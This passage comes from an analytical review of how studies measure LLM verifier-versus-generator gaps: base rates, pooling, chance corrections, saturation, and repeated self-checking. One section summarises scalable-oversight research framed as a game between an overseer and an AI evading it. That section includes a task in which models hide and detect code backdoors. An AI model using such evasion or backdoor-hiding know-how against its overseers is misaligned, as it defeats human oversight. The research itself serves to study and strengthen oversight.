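A rising relative gap is therefore weak evidence of better checking, but a falling one is more informative. If the verifier stays constant, the relative gap can only rise as the generator gets more accurate. If the gap falls instead, the verifier's acceptance rate for wrong answers must have risen relative to its rate for correct ones. In the table, the relative gap drops from 50% to 10% between the second row and the last, and only the change in false acceptance can explain that.

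A reader can also remove the base rate from a published result that gives only accuracy before and after filtering, because filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *t* ÷ *f*. In the first three rows, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:3, from 1:1 to 3:1 and from 9:1 to 27:1, a factor of three each time. In the last row they go from 9:1 to about 10:1, a factor of 1.1.

Because only this ratio matters, neither gap reflects how many correct answers the verifier rejects. A verifier that accepts 9% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones has the same gaps as one that accepts 90% and 30%, but it needs ten times as many attempts to accept an answer. If the generator is right half the time, the stricter verifier accepts an answer within ten attempts on only 46% of problems. Any report of a gap should therefore include the recognition rate, or at least the share of answers accepted.

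### Pooling answers or averaging over problems

The formula treats all the answers as one pool, but a generator is usually much more accurate on some problems than on others. Suppose it answers two problems 100 times each, getting 90 right on one and 10 right on the other, and the verifier again accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Filtering then raises accuracy from 90% to 96% on the easy problem and from 10% to 25% on the hard one.

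| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 200 answers | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 50% |
| Average accuracy over the two problems | 50% | 61% | 11 points | 21% |
| Average the two relative gaps | – | – | – | 40% |

Pooling gives the larger absolute gap because filtering changes the mix of problems. The verifier accepts 84 answers to the easy problem and only 36 to the hard one, so the accepted pool is more accurate partly because it contains fewer attempts at the hard problem. That is fine for someone filtering training data, who can do without some problems, but a user who needs answers to both problems gains only the 11 points.

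Lu and colleagues pool attempts across problems, while Zhou and colleagues and Song and colleagues score each problem separately and then average. Lu and colleagues describe their measure as the improvement from resampling each problem until the verifier accepts an answer, but resampling without limit would give the average over problems instead. They tested the measure on 144 solver-verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem, and it correlated more strongly with the real improvement at ten attempts than at three. This supports using the measure to rank pairs, but it doesn't show that the predicted improvements are the right size, because a measure that was always double the real improvement would correlate just as well.

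The scores also differ when the verifier rejects all 64 answers to a problem. Zhou and colleagues then fall back on the unfiltered answers, so correctly rejecting 64 wrong answers doesn't improve the verifier's score. In a pooled score, those rejections would raise precision.

Averaging relative gaps across problems, as Song and colleagues do, has a further problem, because the divisor is tiny when the generator nearly always solves a problem. On four-by-four Sudoku, Llama-3-70B solved 1.63% of its attempts, and filtering lowered this by 0.84 points. Dividing that drop by the room left for improvement gives a relative gap of about −0.9%, but the reported figure is −36%. A single puzzle could cause a difference this large. If the model got 127 of 128 attempts at a puzzle right and the filter kept only the wrong one, that puzzle's relative gap would be −127, which would lower the average over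 288 puzzles by 44 percentage points. For Llama-2-7B, the absolute and relative gaps have opposite signs, −0.13 and +0.45. If the generator always solves a problem, there is no room for improvement, so the relative gap is zero divided by zero, and the analyst has to drop the problem or choose a value.

### Why gains peak for weak to medium generators

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers from all their generators on 181 maths problems that the average model solves 70% to 80% of the time. The absolute gap was largest for weak to medium generators. They attribute this to GPT-4o detecting many of these generators' errors while still recognising a fair share of their correct answers, whereas its detection rate drops sharply for stronger generators.

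The base rate alone would produce a similar peak. For a verifier with constant rates, the absolute gap is largest when

> *p* = √*f* ÷ (√*t* + √*f*)

which is always below 50% for a verifier that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, it is 37%. On problems that the average model solves 70% to 80% of the time, a generator with 37% accuracy is a weak one. On problems that the average model solves 30% to 40% of the time, it is a medium one. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the peak stays among weak to medium generators on all but the hardest problems, those with an average success rate below 30%. There, constant rates would put the peak among stronger-than-average generators.

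It is harder to say how much of the fall past the peak comes from the base rate, even with full information. Suppose a medium generator is right 40% of the time and a strong one is right 95% of the time. The verifier accepts 30% of the medium generator's errors and 80% of the strong one's, and its recognition rate is 90% for both.

| | Accepts 30% of wrong answers | Accepts 80% of wrong answers |
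|---|---|---|
| Generator right 40% of the time | 26.7 points (relative gap 44%) | 2.9 points (5%) |
| Generator right 95% of the time | 3.3 points (relative gap 66%) | 0.5 points (11%) |

The absolute gap falls from 26.7 points to 0.5. Raising the base rate alone would lower it to 3.3, and raising false acceptance alone would lower it to 2.9. Either change alone would produce about 90% of the fall, so the two effects can't be added up as shares of a total. The peak would look much the same whether or not errors had become harder to catch, so it is poor evidence for Zhou and colleagues' explanation. The relative gap distinguishes the two cases better here, because it would rise from 44% to 66% if only the base rate changed but falls to 11% when false acceptance rises as well.

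Their explanation is still partly right, because they measured the detection rate directly and it does fall as generators get stronger. Whatever the cause, someone with a fixed verifier gains the most accuracy by filtering a weak to medium generator. Plotting the gap against each generator's accuracy on the 181 problems, beside the curve for a constant verifier, would show how far the measured gaps fall below what the base rate predicts. That curve should come from applying the formula to each problem and averaging the results, since applying it to a generator's overall accuracy makes the expected gap too large.

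The base rate also affects a second result in the same study, that GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrinks when the generator is strong. Suppose both verifiers accept 90% of correct answers, but the better one accepts 30% of wrong answers and the worse one 60%. With a generator that is right half the time, their absolute gaps are 25 and 10 points. At 90% accuracy, the gaps are 6 and 3 points, so the advantage shrinks from 15 points to about 3 even though neither verifier has changed. Zhou and colleagues found that the detection rates converge as well, so the base rate explains only part of their result. But in the example with 90% accuracy, 3.6% of the answers accepted by the better verifier are wrong, compared with 6.9% for the worse one. A small difference in points can therefore mean nearly twice as many mistakes, which for many uses would justify paying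 for the better verifier.

### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports that weaker models produce more false positives than stronger ones. This seems to contradict Iyengar, who found on the same two programming benchmarks that the false acceptance rate rises with the generator's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

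In both studies, a false positive is a program that passes the benchmark's original tests but fails a more extensive set. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted them to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Iyengar divides the number of false positives by the number of wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues divide it by the number of programs that pass the original tests, so their rate is one minus precision.

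An example using Iyengar's two rates shows how both trends can hold. In this example, the weaker model is right 10% of the time and the stronger one 90% of the time. The original tests accept every correct program, as Stroebl and colleagues assume.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct | 200 | 1,800 |
| Wrong | 1,800 | 200 |
| Wrong but accepted | 27 | 62 |
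| Share of wrong programs accepted | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The stronger model's errors are about 20 times as likely to pass the tests, but its accepted programs are still more likely to be correct, because nearly everything it writes is correct. Even if the tests caught the same share of every model's errors, a larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs would be wrong. The result in Stroebl and colleagues therefore doesn't depend on their speculation that weaker models have a worse "true understanding" of the tasks and write fragile solutions that exploit gaps in the tests.

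Their rate suits their question, which is whether a weak model can match a strong one by trying again until its program passes. In the example, 88% of the weaker model's accepted programs are correct, so resampling it without limit gives about 88% accuracy if all problems are equally hard. The stronger model reaches 90% with one attempt. But the rate is weak evidence about whether stronger models' errors are harder to catch.

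Stroebl and colleagues also found that the longer a model keeps trying, the more likely an accepted program is to be wrong. They attribute this to the difficulty of the problems that remain. In the settings of their theoretical model, Llama-3.1-8B is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones on both kinds of task. These settings imply that 16% of the programs accepted on a first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on a second attempt and 58% on a third. The tests' error rates stay the same throughout, but after two rejections 97% of the remaining tasks are hard.

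### Subtracting solving accuracy from judging accuracy

Some studies compare two separate scores: how often a model judges answers correctly and how often it solves the problems. If the difference is negative, they conclude that judging is harder than solving. When a model judges its own answers, the difference is

> judging accuracy − solving accuracy = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) − *p*(1 − *t*)

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong and rejected, and the second is the share that are correct and rejected. As a model gets better at solving, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reject by mistake, so the difference falls even if *t* and *f* stay the same. Many studies instead use a balanced set of answers, half of them correct. Judging accuracy then doesn't depend on the base rate, but solving accuracy is still subtracted from it, so the difference falls by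 one point for each point that solving accuracy rises.

This table uses the same verifier as before, with 90% recognition and 30% false acceptance, and adds one that decides by tossing a coin:

| Solving accuracy | Absolute gap from filtering | Judging minus solving, own answers | Judging minus solving, balanced set | Coin toss minus solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +15 | +62 | +70 | +40 |
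| 50% | +25 | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| 90% | +6 | −2 | −10 | −40 |

In the last row, the model is worse at judging than at solving by this measure, yet filtering its answers still raises accuracy from 90% to 96%. In the first row, a coin toss scores 40 points higher at judging than the model does at solving, though filtering answers by coin toss doesn't raise accuracy.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) finds that language models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. This result is expected for models that solve most of the tasks, even when their checking is useful. If half the answers being checked are correct, a model that solves 90% of the problems has to get at least 90% of its verdicts right to be as accurate at verifying as at solving. Lower verification accuracy would be more surprising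 for a model that solves 30% of the problems, because tossing a coin would get 50% of the verdicts right, 20 points above its solving accuracy.

The study's other findings don't depend on the subtraction. Models are more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, they miss small errors in nearly correct solutions, and they do better when given explicit criteria. The first two agree with the low detection rates in earlier sections, and they would matter even if judging accuracy had been higher than solving accuracy.

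Pandit and colleagues make a similar comparison on olympiad proofs and get the opposite sign. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged the steps of their own solutions, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this result is easy to get when 42% of all steps are wrong. Accepting every step would make the two shares equal, so catching even a few errors puts judging ahead. GPT-4.1 accepts 98% of the correct steps and rejects only 14% of the wrong ones, yet on the full set of steps its judging accuracy would be about five points above the share of steps that are correct.

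All three verifiers in the comparison are the frontier generators themselves, so the result can't show whether less powerful verifiers would be enough. Pandit and colleagues nevertheless take it as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not have to be as powerful as frontier generators.

The two studies' findings about checking ability may be consistent. The difference is positive when the odds that an answer is correct are lower than the verifier's detection rate divided by its false rejection rate. In the olympiad proofs those odds are about 1.4 to 1, so a verifier only has to reject wrong steps more than 1.4 times as often as correct ones. For a model judging its own answers to problems it solves 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1. If it wrongly rejected 5% of its correct answers, it would have to catch 95% of its errors for the difference to reach zero.

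### Scores that don't depend on the base rate

Balanced accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues use to compare verifiers, does not depend on the base rate. For the verifier in the tables, it is 80% whatever the base rate, but it drops to 55% when false acceptance rises to 80%. Guessing always scores 50%, so doubling the distance from 50% gives a score that runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgment. This score equals *t* − *f*, known in medical testing as Youden's index, and it is 0.6 in the first three rows of the earlier table and 0.1 in the last.

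Other corrections for chance make the score depend on the base rate again. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement that would occur if the verifier accepted the same share of answers at random. For the constant verifier, kappa also follows a hump as the base rate increases, rising from 0.28 at a base rate of 10% to 0.60 at 50%, then falling to 0.47 at 90%.

Balanced accuracy still depends on how lenient the verifier is. In the earlier bell-curve example, where the reward model scored all of the stronger generator's answers higher, balanced accuracy at a shared threshold is 83% for the weaker generator and 69% for the stronger one. The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem because it covers every threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 92% for both generators in the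 example.

A verifier that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect" has no threshold to vary, so its ROC area equals its balanced accuracy. ROC area adds information only when the scores are graded. Song and colleagues obtained graded scores in two ways, by taking the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct" and by asking the model for a mark from 1 to 10. With the second method, the most common mark was 10 for every model, which leaves many ties. An experimenter can also ask for the verdict many times and count the acceptances, but this takes many more model calls.

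Pooling answers across problems can also mislead here. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 answers to the easy problem are correct, and 10 of 100 answers to the hard one are. A verifier that accepts every answer to the easy problem and rejects every answer to the hard one accepts 90% of all correct answers and rejects 90% of all wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy and its ROC area are both 90%. Yet it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one on either problem. Computing the rates within each problem and then averaging them lowers both scores to 50%. This method needs both right and wrong answers to the same problem, so it can't be used with only one attempt per problem. Zhou and colleagues' 64 attempts per problem often include both.

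A chance correction can also fix the error that comes from subtracting a verifier's solving accuracy from its balanced accuracy, at least for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a verifier has no checking skill, so it answers the question itself and accepts the generator's answer if the two match. If it solves 70% of four-option questions, it accepts 70% of correct answers. It also accepts 10% of wrong answers if its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options and are unrelated to the generator's. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 80%, ten points above its solving accuracy, and a study that subtracted one from the other would report that judging was easier than solving.

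Rescaling both scores so that guessing scores 0 removes this advantage. Solving becomes (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.6, and judging becomes *t* − *f* = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.6. The two are equal for any number of options and any solving accuracy, so a positive difference after rescaling means the model judges better than it could by solving the question and comparing answers. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to choose the same wrong options. If the verifier and generator do this, solving and comparing works less well, and a verifier that relies on it would have a negative rescaled difference.

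## Ceilings and floors: keeping the models within range of the test

A model that solves 98% of a test can gain only two more points, however much it improves. This is a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs at the bottom of the scale, where models of very different ability all score close to zero or to chance. Both can distort a trend in the verification gap, because scores for producing answers and scores for judging them usually reach the ends of their scales at different times.

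Suppose a model's ability is a number *x*, and the share of problems it solves follows the S-shaped logistic curve:

> s(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

The same model judges answers with accuracy s(*x* + 1), so its judging is always one unit of ability ahead of its producing. The last two columns of the table show the results if guessing alone scores 50% on the judging test, as it usually does.

| Ability *x* | Producing | Judging | Gap | Judging, if guessing earns 50% | Gap, if guessing earns 50% |
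|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 12% | 7 points | 56% | 51 points |
| −0.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points | 81% | 43 points |
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 3 points | 99% | 4 points |

Without guessing, the gap grows from 7 points to 24 and then shrinks to 3, although judging has the same advantage in every row. Someone who tested only the two weaker models would report that the gap grows with scale, while someone who tested only the two stronger ones would report that it shrinks. With guessing, the gap only shrinks. It is largest, at 51 points, for the model that can do almost nothing, and 44 of those points are credit for guessing.

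### The gap in factual knowledge

Davidson and colleagues found that a gap opened and then closed as models learned new facts. They invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. After each pass through the data, they asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was right. Neither kind of question appeared in the training data.

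In all eight models, judging improved before producing. The gap opened while judging was well above chance and producing was still near zero, and it usually closed as both approached their ceilings. It closed faster in larger models and never closed in Phi-4 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. So if a small and a large model were tested after the same amount of training, the large one could have the smaller gap simply because it was closer to its ceiling. A constant head start for judging would produce much the same pattern, so the opening and closing of the gap don't show that judging's advantage grew and then disappeared.

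When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the gap reopened. Scores for producing the original facts collapsed, while scores for judging them declined gradually and settled at a higher level. The models had evidently learned to recognise the facts more securely than to recall them, but the ceiling had hidden this difference when both scores were near the top.

They derive three regimes from these experiments. With too little exposure to a fact, a model can neither produce it nor judge it. With more, it can judge the fact but not produce it, and with enough it can do both. They looked for the same regimes in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, whose training data is secret, using facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. Older events tended to fall in the first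 two regimes and recent ones in the third. Share prices reached the third regime earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. This is weaker evidence than the training experiments, because topic and year are only a rough guide to how often a model saw a fact, but the order is the one expected from the regimes.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. This suggests a gap of 34 points. Rescaling balanced accuracy so that guessing earns 0 reduces it to 68% and the gap to 18 points.

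This correction changes the comparison across model sizes. Davidson and colleagues report that distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. The first three columns of figures below give their results, averaged over the three topics, and the last two apply the rescaling.

| Model | Producing | Judging | Raw gap | Judging, rescaled | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
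| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 | 46% | +1 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 | 26% | −4 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 | −22% | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 | 66% | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 | 64% | +2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 | 34% | −2 |

GPT 5.4 nano has the largest raw gap of the six, although it produced no right answers and judged worse than chance. Part of that gap comes from refusals, because it declined most questions on the less covered topics but never declined to judge. After rescaling, the gap no longer widens as the models get smaller. The averages near zero can still include topics with a gap, because they combine topics in different regimes. GPT 5.4, for example, clearly has a gap on the older basketball games.

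Davidson and colleagues give a correction for chance that subtracts the score of the best constant guess. On a balanced test, this limits the judging score to 50%, while the producing score can still reach 100%. A model that knew every fact would then seem 50 points worse at judging than at producing, so the corrected judging score has to be doubled before the producing score is subtracted from it.

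A missing gap is just as ambiguous. Song and colleagues found no gap for Qwen-2 models on a set of factual questions, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the facts often enough for the two scores to converge. But the gap is also missing in the first regime, where both abilities are at the floor. Papers should report both accuracies beside the gap so that readers can tell which case applies.

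### Better solvers as verifiers

Saturation also affects comparisons between verifiers. Zhou and colleagues plotted the balanced accuracy of their 15 verifiers against how often each one solves the problems itself, and found that the relationship depends on problem difficulty. On hard problems, which the average model solves 10% to 30% of the time, better solvers are barely better judges. In maths, balanced accuracy levels off at around 65% after an initial rise, and in the other two subject areas it is flat throughout. On medium problems (40% to 50%), balanced accuracy rises linearly with the verifier's solve rate. On easy problems (80% to 90%), it rises linearly until the verifier solves about 90% of the problems, then rises steeply.

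A ceiling on solving would produce the upturn on easy problems. A model that goes from solving 90% to 99% raises its odds of success from 9:1 to 99:1, a factor of 11. The same factor would take a model from 50% to 92%, but here it adds only nine points, so a large improvement in ability looks like a small step to the right. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly everything, but their judging differs by about ten points. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to abilities other than solving, such as noticing subtle mistakes. They may be right, but Qwen3-32B is also the better solver, and these problems are too easy to show that difference.

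The plateau on hard problems is more puzzling, because 65% is far below 100%. Zhou and colleagues point out that even the verifiers best at solving such problems get no more than about 60% of them right, and suggest that reliable checking needs more ability than that. The labels may also lower the scores, because right answers with flawed reasoning are labeled correct. *ProcessBench* reports that 32% of right answers on OlympiadBench, one of the benchmarks in the grid, have flawed reasoning. At that rate, a verifier that caught every flaw would have a measured balanced accuracy of only about 84%. Problems with wrong answer keys also tend to land in the hard groups, because correct solutions to them count as failures.

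The evidence for the curved shapes is fairly weak. Each plot has only 15 points, and a flexible curve will nearly always fit 15 points better than a straight line. The result on medium problems, where the flexible curve fit almost no better than the line, is more informative. The difficulty groups also depend on the models used to define them, so a current frontier model would probably solve many of the "hard" problems easily.

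#### When two verifiers look alike

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a filter shrinks on the easiest and hardest problems, and when the generator is strong. In these cases, neither verifier adds more than about ten points.

This doesn't mean the two are equally good. In the earlier example of two verifiers that accept 30% and 60% of wrong answers, the gains converged when the generator made few errors. They also converge when the generator is rarely right, because there are hardly any correct answers to keep. At 3% generator accuracy, the better verifier adds 5.5 points and the worse one 1.4, compared with 25 and 10 at 50% accuracy.

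Some of the convergence is real, though, since the two detection rates converge as well. On the reasoning problems in ordinary language, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of the strongest generator's wrong answers than GPT-4o did, though both rejected fewer than half. Zhou and colleagues note that the verifiers converge where neither is much use. This convergence may justify choosing the cheaper verifier for those problems. To claim that the two are equally able, an experimenter would need problems on which a better verifier could score higher, and an interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that matters.

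### A possible threshold for self-improvement

A floor may also determine whether a model can improve by training on its own verdicts. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Gemma 3 models of three sizes wrote eight solutions to each training puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. They then trained to prefer solutions they had mostly accepted over ones they had mostly rejected. For comparison, the same models were trained on labels from the answer key.

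| Model | Accuracy before | After training on own verdicts | After training on the key | Share of the key's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its own verdicts are informative enough to help. The Gemma results only place such a threshold somewhere between 8% and 31%. Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 17%, got about a sixth of the gain that the answer key provided, which fits either a threshold above 17% or a gradual rise. The 1B model's small gain came from the best of four settings for how many of the 16 verdicts had to agree, and the other three settings made the model worse. The 4B and 12B models both got about 60% of the gain available to them, although the 12B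 model gained far fewer points.

The 1B model is at the floor. A puzzle with *N* people has 2^*N* possible answers, so random guessing on the test puzzles, which have two to eight people, would score 7.1% on average. The model scored 7.8%, so most of its right answers are probably lucky. When Qi and colleagues gave it 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to judge, it accepted only 16 of the right ones. Rejecting a lucky answer is reasonable if the reasoning behind it is bad. Otherwise, rejecting so many right solutions is a serious handicap in training, because the model discards most of the examples it should learn from.

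The same test gives a balanced accuracy of 51% for the 1B model and 55% for the 4B model. With so few solutions, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 42% to 60% and 45% to 65%. The test can't distinguish either model from chance, or the two models from each other, so it can't explain why only the larger one improved.

### Plateaus in ability

In the logistic example, ability keeps growing after the score stops rising. On some tasks, extra ability stops helping altogether. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, always draw, however clever they are otherwise. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to get past it. They measure skill on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning. In their model, skill at a game is flat until a player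 has enough general ability to play at all, then rises in a straight line with that ability, and then levels off.

They tested this by having language models write programs to play a counting game, in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The programs' skill was flat across the weakest models, rose with stronger ones, and levelled off once the models found the perfect strategy of landing on 1, 6, 11 and 16.

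Engels and colleagues then studied four games closer to real oversight, and projected how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points above the overseer in general ability. The projections assume that skill doesn't level off, which is a big assumption because the 14 models they tested span only 274 points. Oversight would succeed less often than projected if the overseer's skill levelled off first, and more often if the other AI's did.

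The highest projected success rate, 51.7%, is for a game in which a judge decides between two debaters. A judge who picked at random would be right half the time, so this score is at the floor. The other three rates, between 9% and 14%, are above the floor because random players would almost never win those games.

One of these games also shows that when weaker models are at the floor in producing flaws, stronger models' flaws can look subtler than they are. One model had to hide a backdoor, a deliberate flaw that a chosen input triggers, in a working program, and another model had to spot it. More capable models won more often at hiding backdoors, but the weaker models often lost because they couldn't write a backdoor that worked at all. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection. This is a counterexample to the trend in Zhou and colleagues'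 grid, but a limited one, because Engels and colleagues say the backdoors were simple and often obvious to humans.

### Detecting saturation and reducing it

Counting the best generator's wrong answers is usually the quickest way to tell whether a test is too easy. Even a test with thousands of problems can leave a verifier with very few errors to judge. In each row here, the verifier rejects 60% of the wrong answers.

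| Wrong answers judged | 95% interval for the detection rate | Answers needed, generator 60% accurate | Answers needed, generator 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% to 83% | 25 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 250 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 1,000 | 40,000 |

With 1,000 problems, the detection rate for the stronger generator could be half or double that of another model, and the test would not show it. Judging scores near 50% are another warning sign, as are solving scores near zero, such as Llama-3-70B's 1.63% on small Sudoku puzzles.

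Sampling more answers narrows the intervals, but repeated attempts at the same problem add less information than attempts at different problems, because a model that keeps failing a problem often makes the same mistake each time. If 100 wrong answers come from five problems, 20 from each, and verdicts on answers to the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 answers carry about as much information as 10 wrong answers to 10 different problems.

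Harder problems bring a strong generator back into range. In the logistic example, making the problems 3.5 units harder moves the model at *x* = 3 down to −0.5 and widens its gap from 3 points to 24. The model is the same in both cases, so a researcher who gave each new model fresh problems at its own level would measure 24 points every time. Comparing models requires some shared problems, but any set that suits the strongest model will be too hard for the weakest. Overlapping sets can link the models, with each one sharing some problems with the next, though errors build up along the chain. Hard problems are also more difficult to label correctly.

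Another option is to make the wrong answers harder to reject. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a certain position in the American singles chart in a given week. The models were better at rejecting false claims about a random song from the top ten than false claims about a song that had held that position a week earlier or later. Using such near misses keeps judging scores further below the ceiling. But it also makes judging harder without changing how hard it is to produce an answer, so the gap shrinks because of the choice of wrong answers.

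Converting scores to log-odds removes the bend in the logistic example and makes the difference between judging and producing exactly 1 at every level, but only after removing the credit for guessing. Raw judging scores start at 50%, and using them would give differences of 3.2, 2.0 and 1.7, which falsely suggest a steady decline. Scores of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds. A score below chance, like GPT 5.4 nano's, becomes negative after rescaling, so its log-odds are undefined.

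Log-odds also magnify noise near the ends of the scale. On 1,000 problems, the difference between 99% and 99.5% is five answers, but in log-odds it is as large as the difference between 50% and 67%. If 1% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 99%, and the conversion makes those wrong keys look like a limit on its ability. Log-odds also can't remove a plateau like the one in the counting game, because the Elo scale is already a log-odds scale. A harder game is needed to distinguish two models that both play perfectly.

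## Errors that survive self-checking and training

A generator's errors can become subtler even if it gets no better at solving problems. If a verifier removes the errors it catches, the ones left are those it missed, which are mostly subtle.

Suppose a generator makes 100 errors, 70 obvious and 30 subtle, and a verifier catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. It catches 63 + 6 = 69 errors, a detection rate of 69%. It misses 7 obvious and 24 subtle errors, so 77% of the survivors are subtle. A second verifier with the same two catch rates, whose misses are independent of the first one's within each type of error, catches 6.3 + 4.8, or about 11, of the 31 survivors. Its detection rate is only 36% because a larger share of the errors it checks are subtle.

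| Passes completed | Obvious errors left | Subtle errors left | Share subtle | Detection rate of the next pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 30% | 69% |
| 1 | 7 | 24 | 77% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 19.2 | 96% | 22% |

If the 100 errors came from 250 answers, and the generator corrected the 69 errors that the first verifier caught, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 88%. Someone comparing the answers before and after would see higher accuracy and errors that are harder to catch, but an improvement in solving ability can produce the same two changes.

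The drop follows from the spread in how hard the errors are to catch. In Han's notation, *a*(*e*) is the chance that a verifier accepts the wrong answer *e*, and for a second, equally good pass:

> false acceptance rate on the second pass = average of *a*(*e*)² ÷ average of *a*(*e*)

In the example this is 0.199 ÷ 0.31, or 64%. The second pass does as well as the first only if every error is equally hard to catch.

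Calculations that ignore this spread greatly overstate the benefit of repeated checking. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that if verifiers' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct, each check an answer passes multiplies its odds of being correct by the same factor, *t* ÷ *f* (recognition over false acceptance). Take a generator that is right 60% of the time and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones. With independent errors, the accepted answers would be 81% correct after one pass, 93% after two and 97% after three. With the mix of obvious and subtle errors above, the figures are 81%, 86% and 88%.

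### Repeating the same check

A second pass by the same verifier may do worse than 36%. That figure assumes that every pass has a fresh 20% chance of catching each subtle error. But the verifier may always catch the same six subtle errors and always miss the other 24, along with the same seven obvious ones. In that case, the first pass would still catch 69 errors, but the second would catch none.

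*Verification Mirage* has results close to this extreme. In one test, medical-image models judged their own answers and used those verdicts as feedback over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but approved by the model. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

Asking a different question can make the same model's second check more independent. In another test from the same study, the model answered the question again and turned any disagreement with the accepted answer into a narrow question about the image. It then looked at the image again without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the false acceptances but also overturned 12% of the correct acceptances. *VeriHarness* (2026) similarly argues that a model can usefully check its own work because several attempts expose disagreements that one attempt hides, and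 a search aimed at one claim can turn up evidence that the model missed while answering.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to write proofs and another to verify them. When the proof writer had to produce and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

### Models that check themselves while answering

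Reasoning models often check their work before giving an answer, so an outside check may be the second one. Lu and colleagues tested whether this explains the small gains from self-checking in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* by searching the models' answers for self-checking phrases. These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's.

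The evidence comes from a keyword search by Lu and colleagues, who counted an output as a match if it contained any of 17 phrases, including "wait", "let me check", "mistake" and "that's not". Longer outputs have more chances to match, and DeepSeek's reasoning chains are longer than Llama3's solutions. If one sentence in 100 contained such a phrase by accident, a ten-sentence solution would match about 10% of the time and a 300-sentence one about 95%.

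The result also depends on which words are on the list. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) describes several lists that other researchers have used. The one from the DeepSeek-R1 work includes "but" and "however", while another published list leaves out "wait". *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" where a model is still reconsidering its approach from those where it is double-checking a solution it has already reached.

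The gap between 2% and 73% is too wide to be explained only by which phrases are on the list, and the phrases can accompany real corrections. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it appears to come from someone else. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89% across 14 open models, according to the summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

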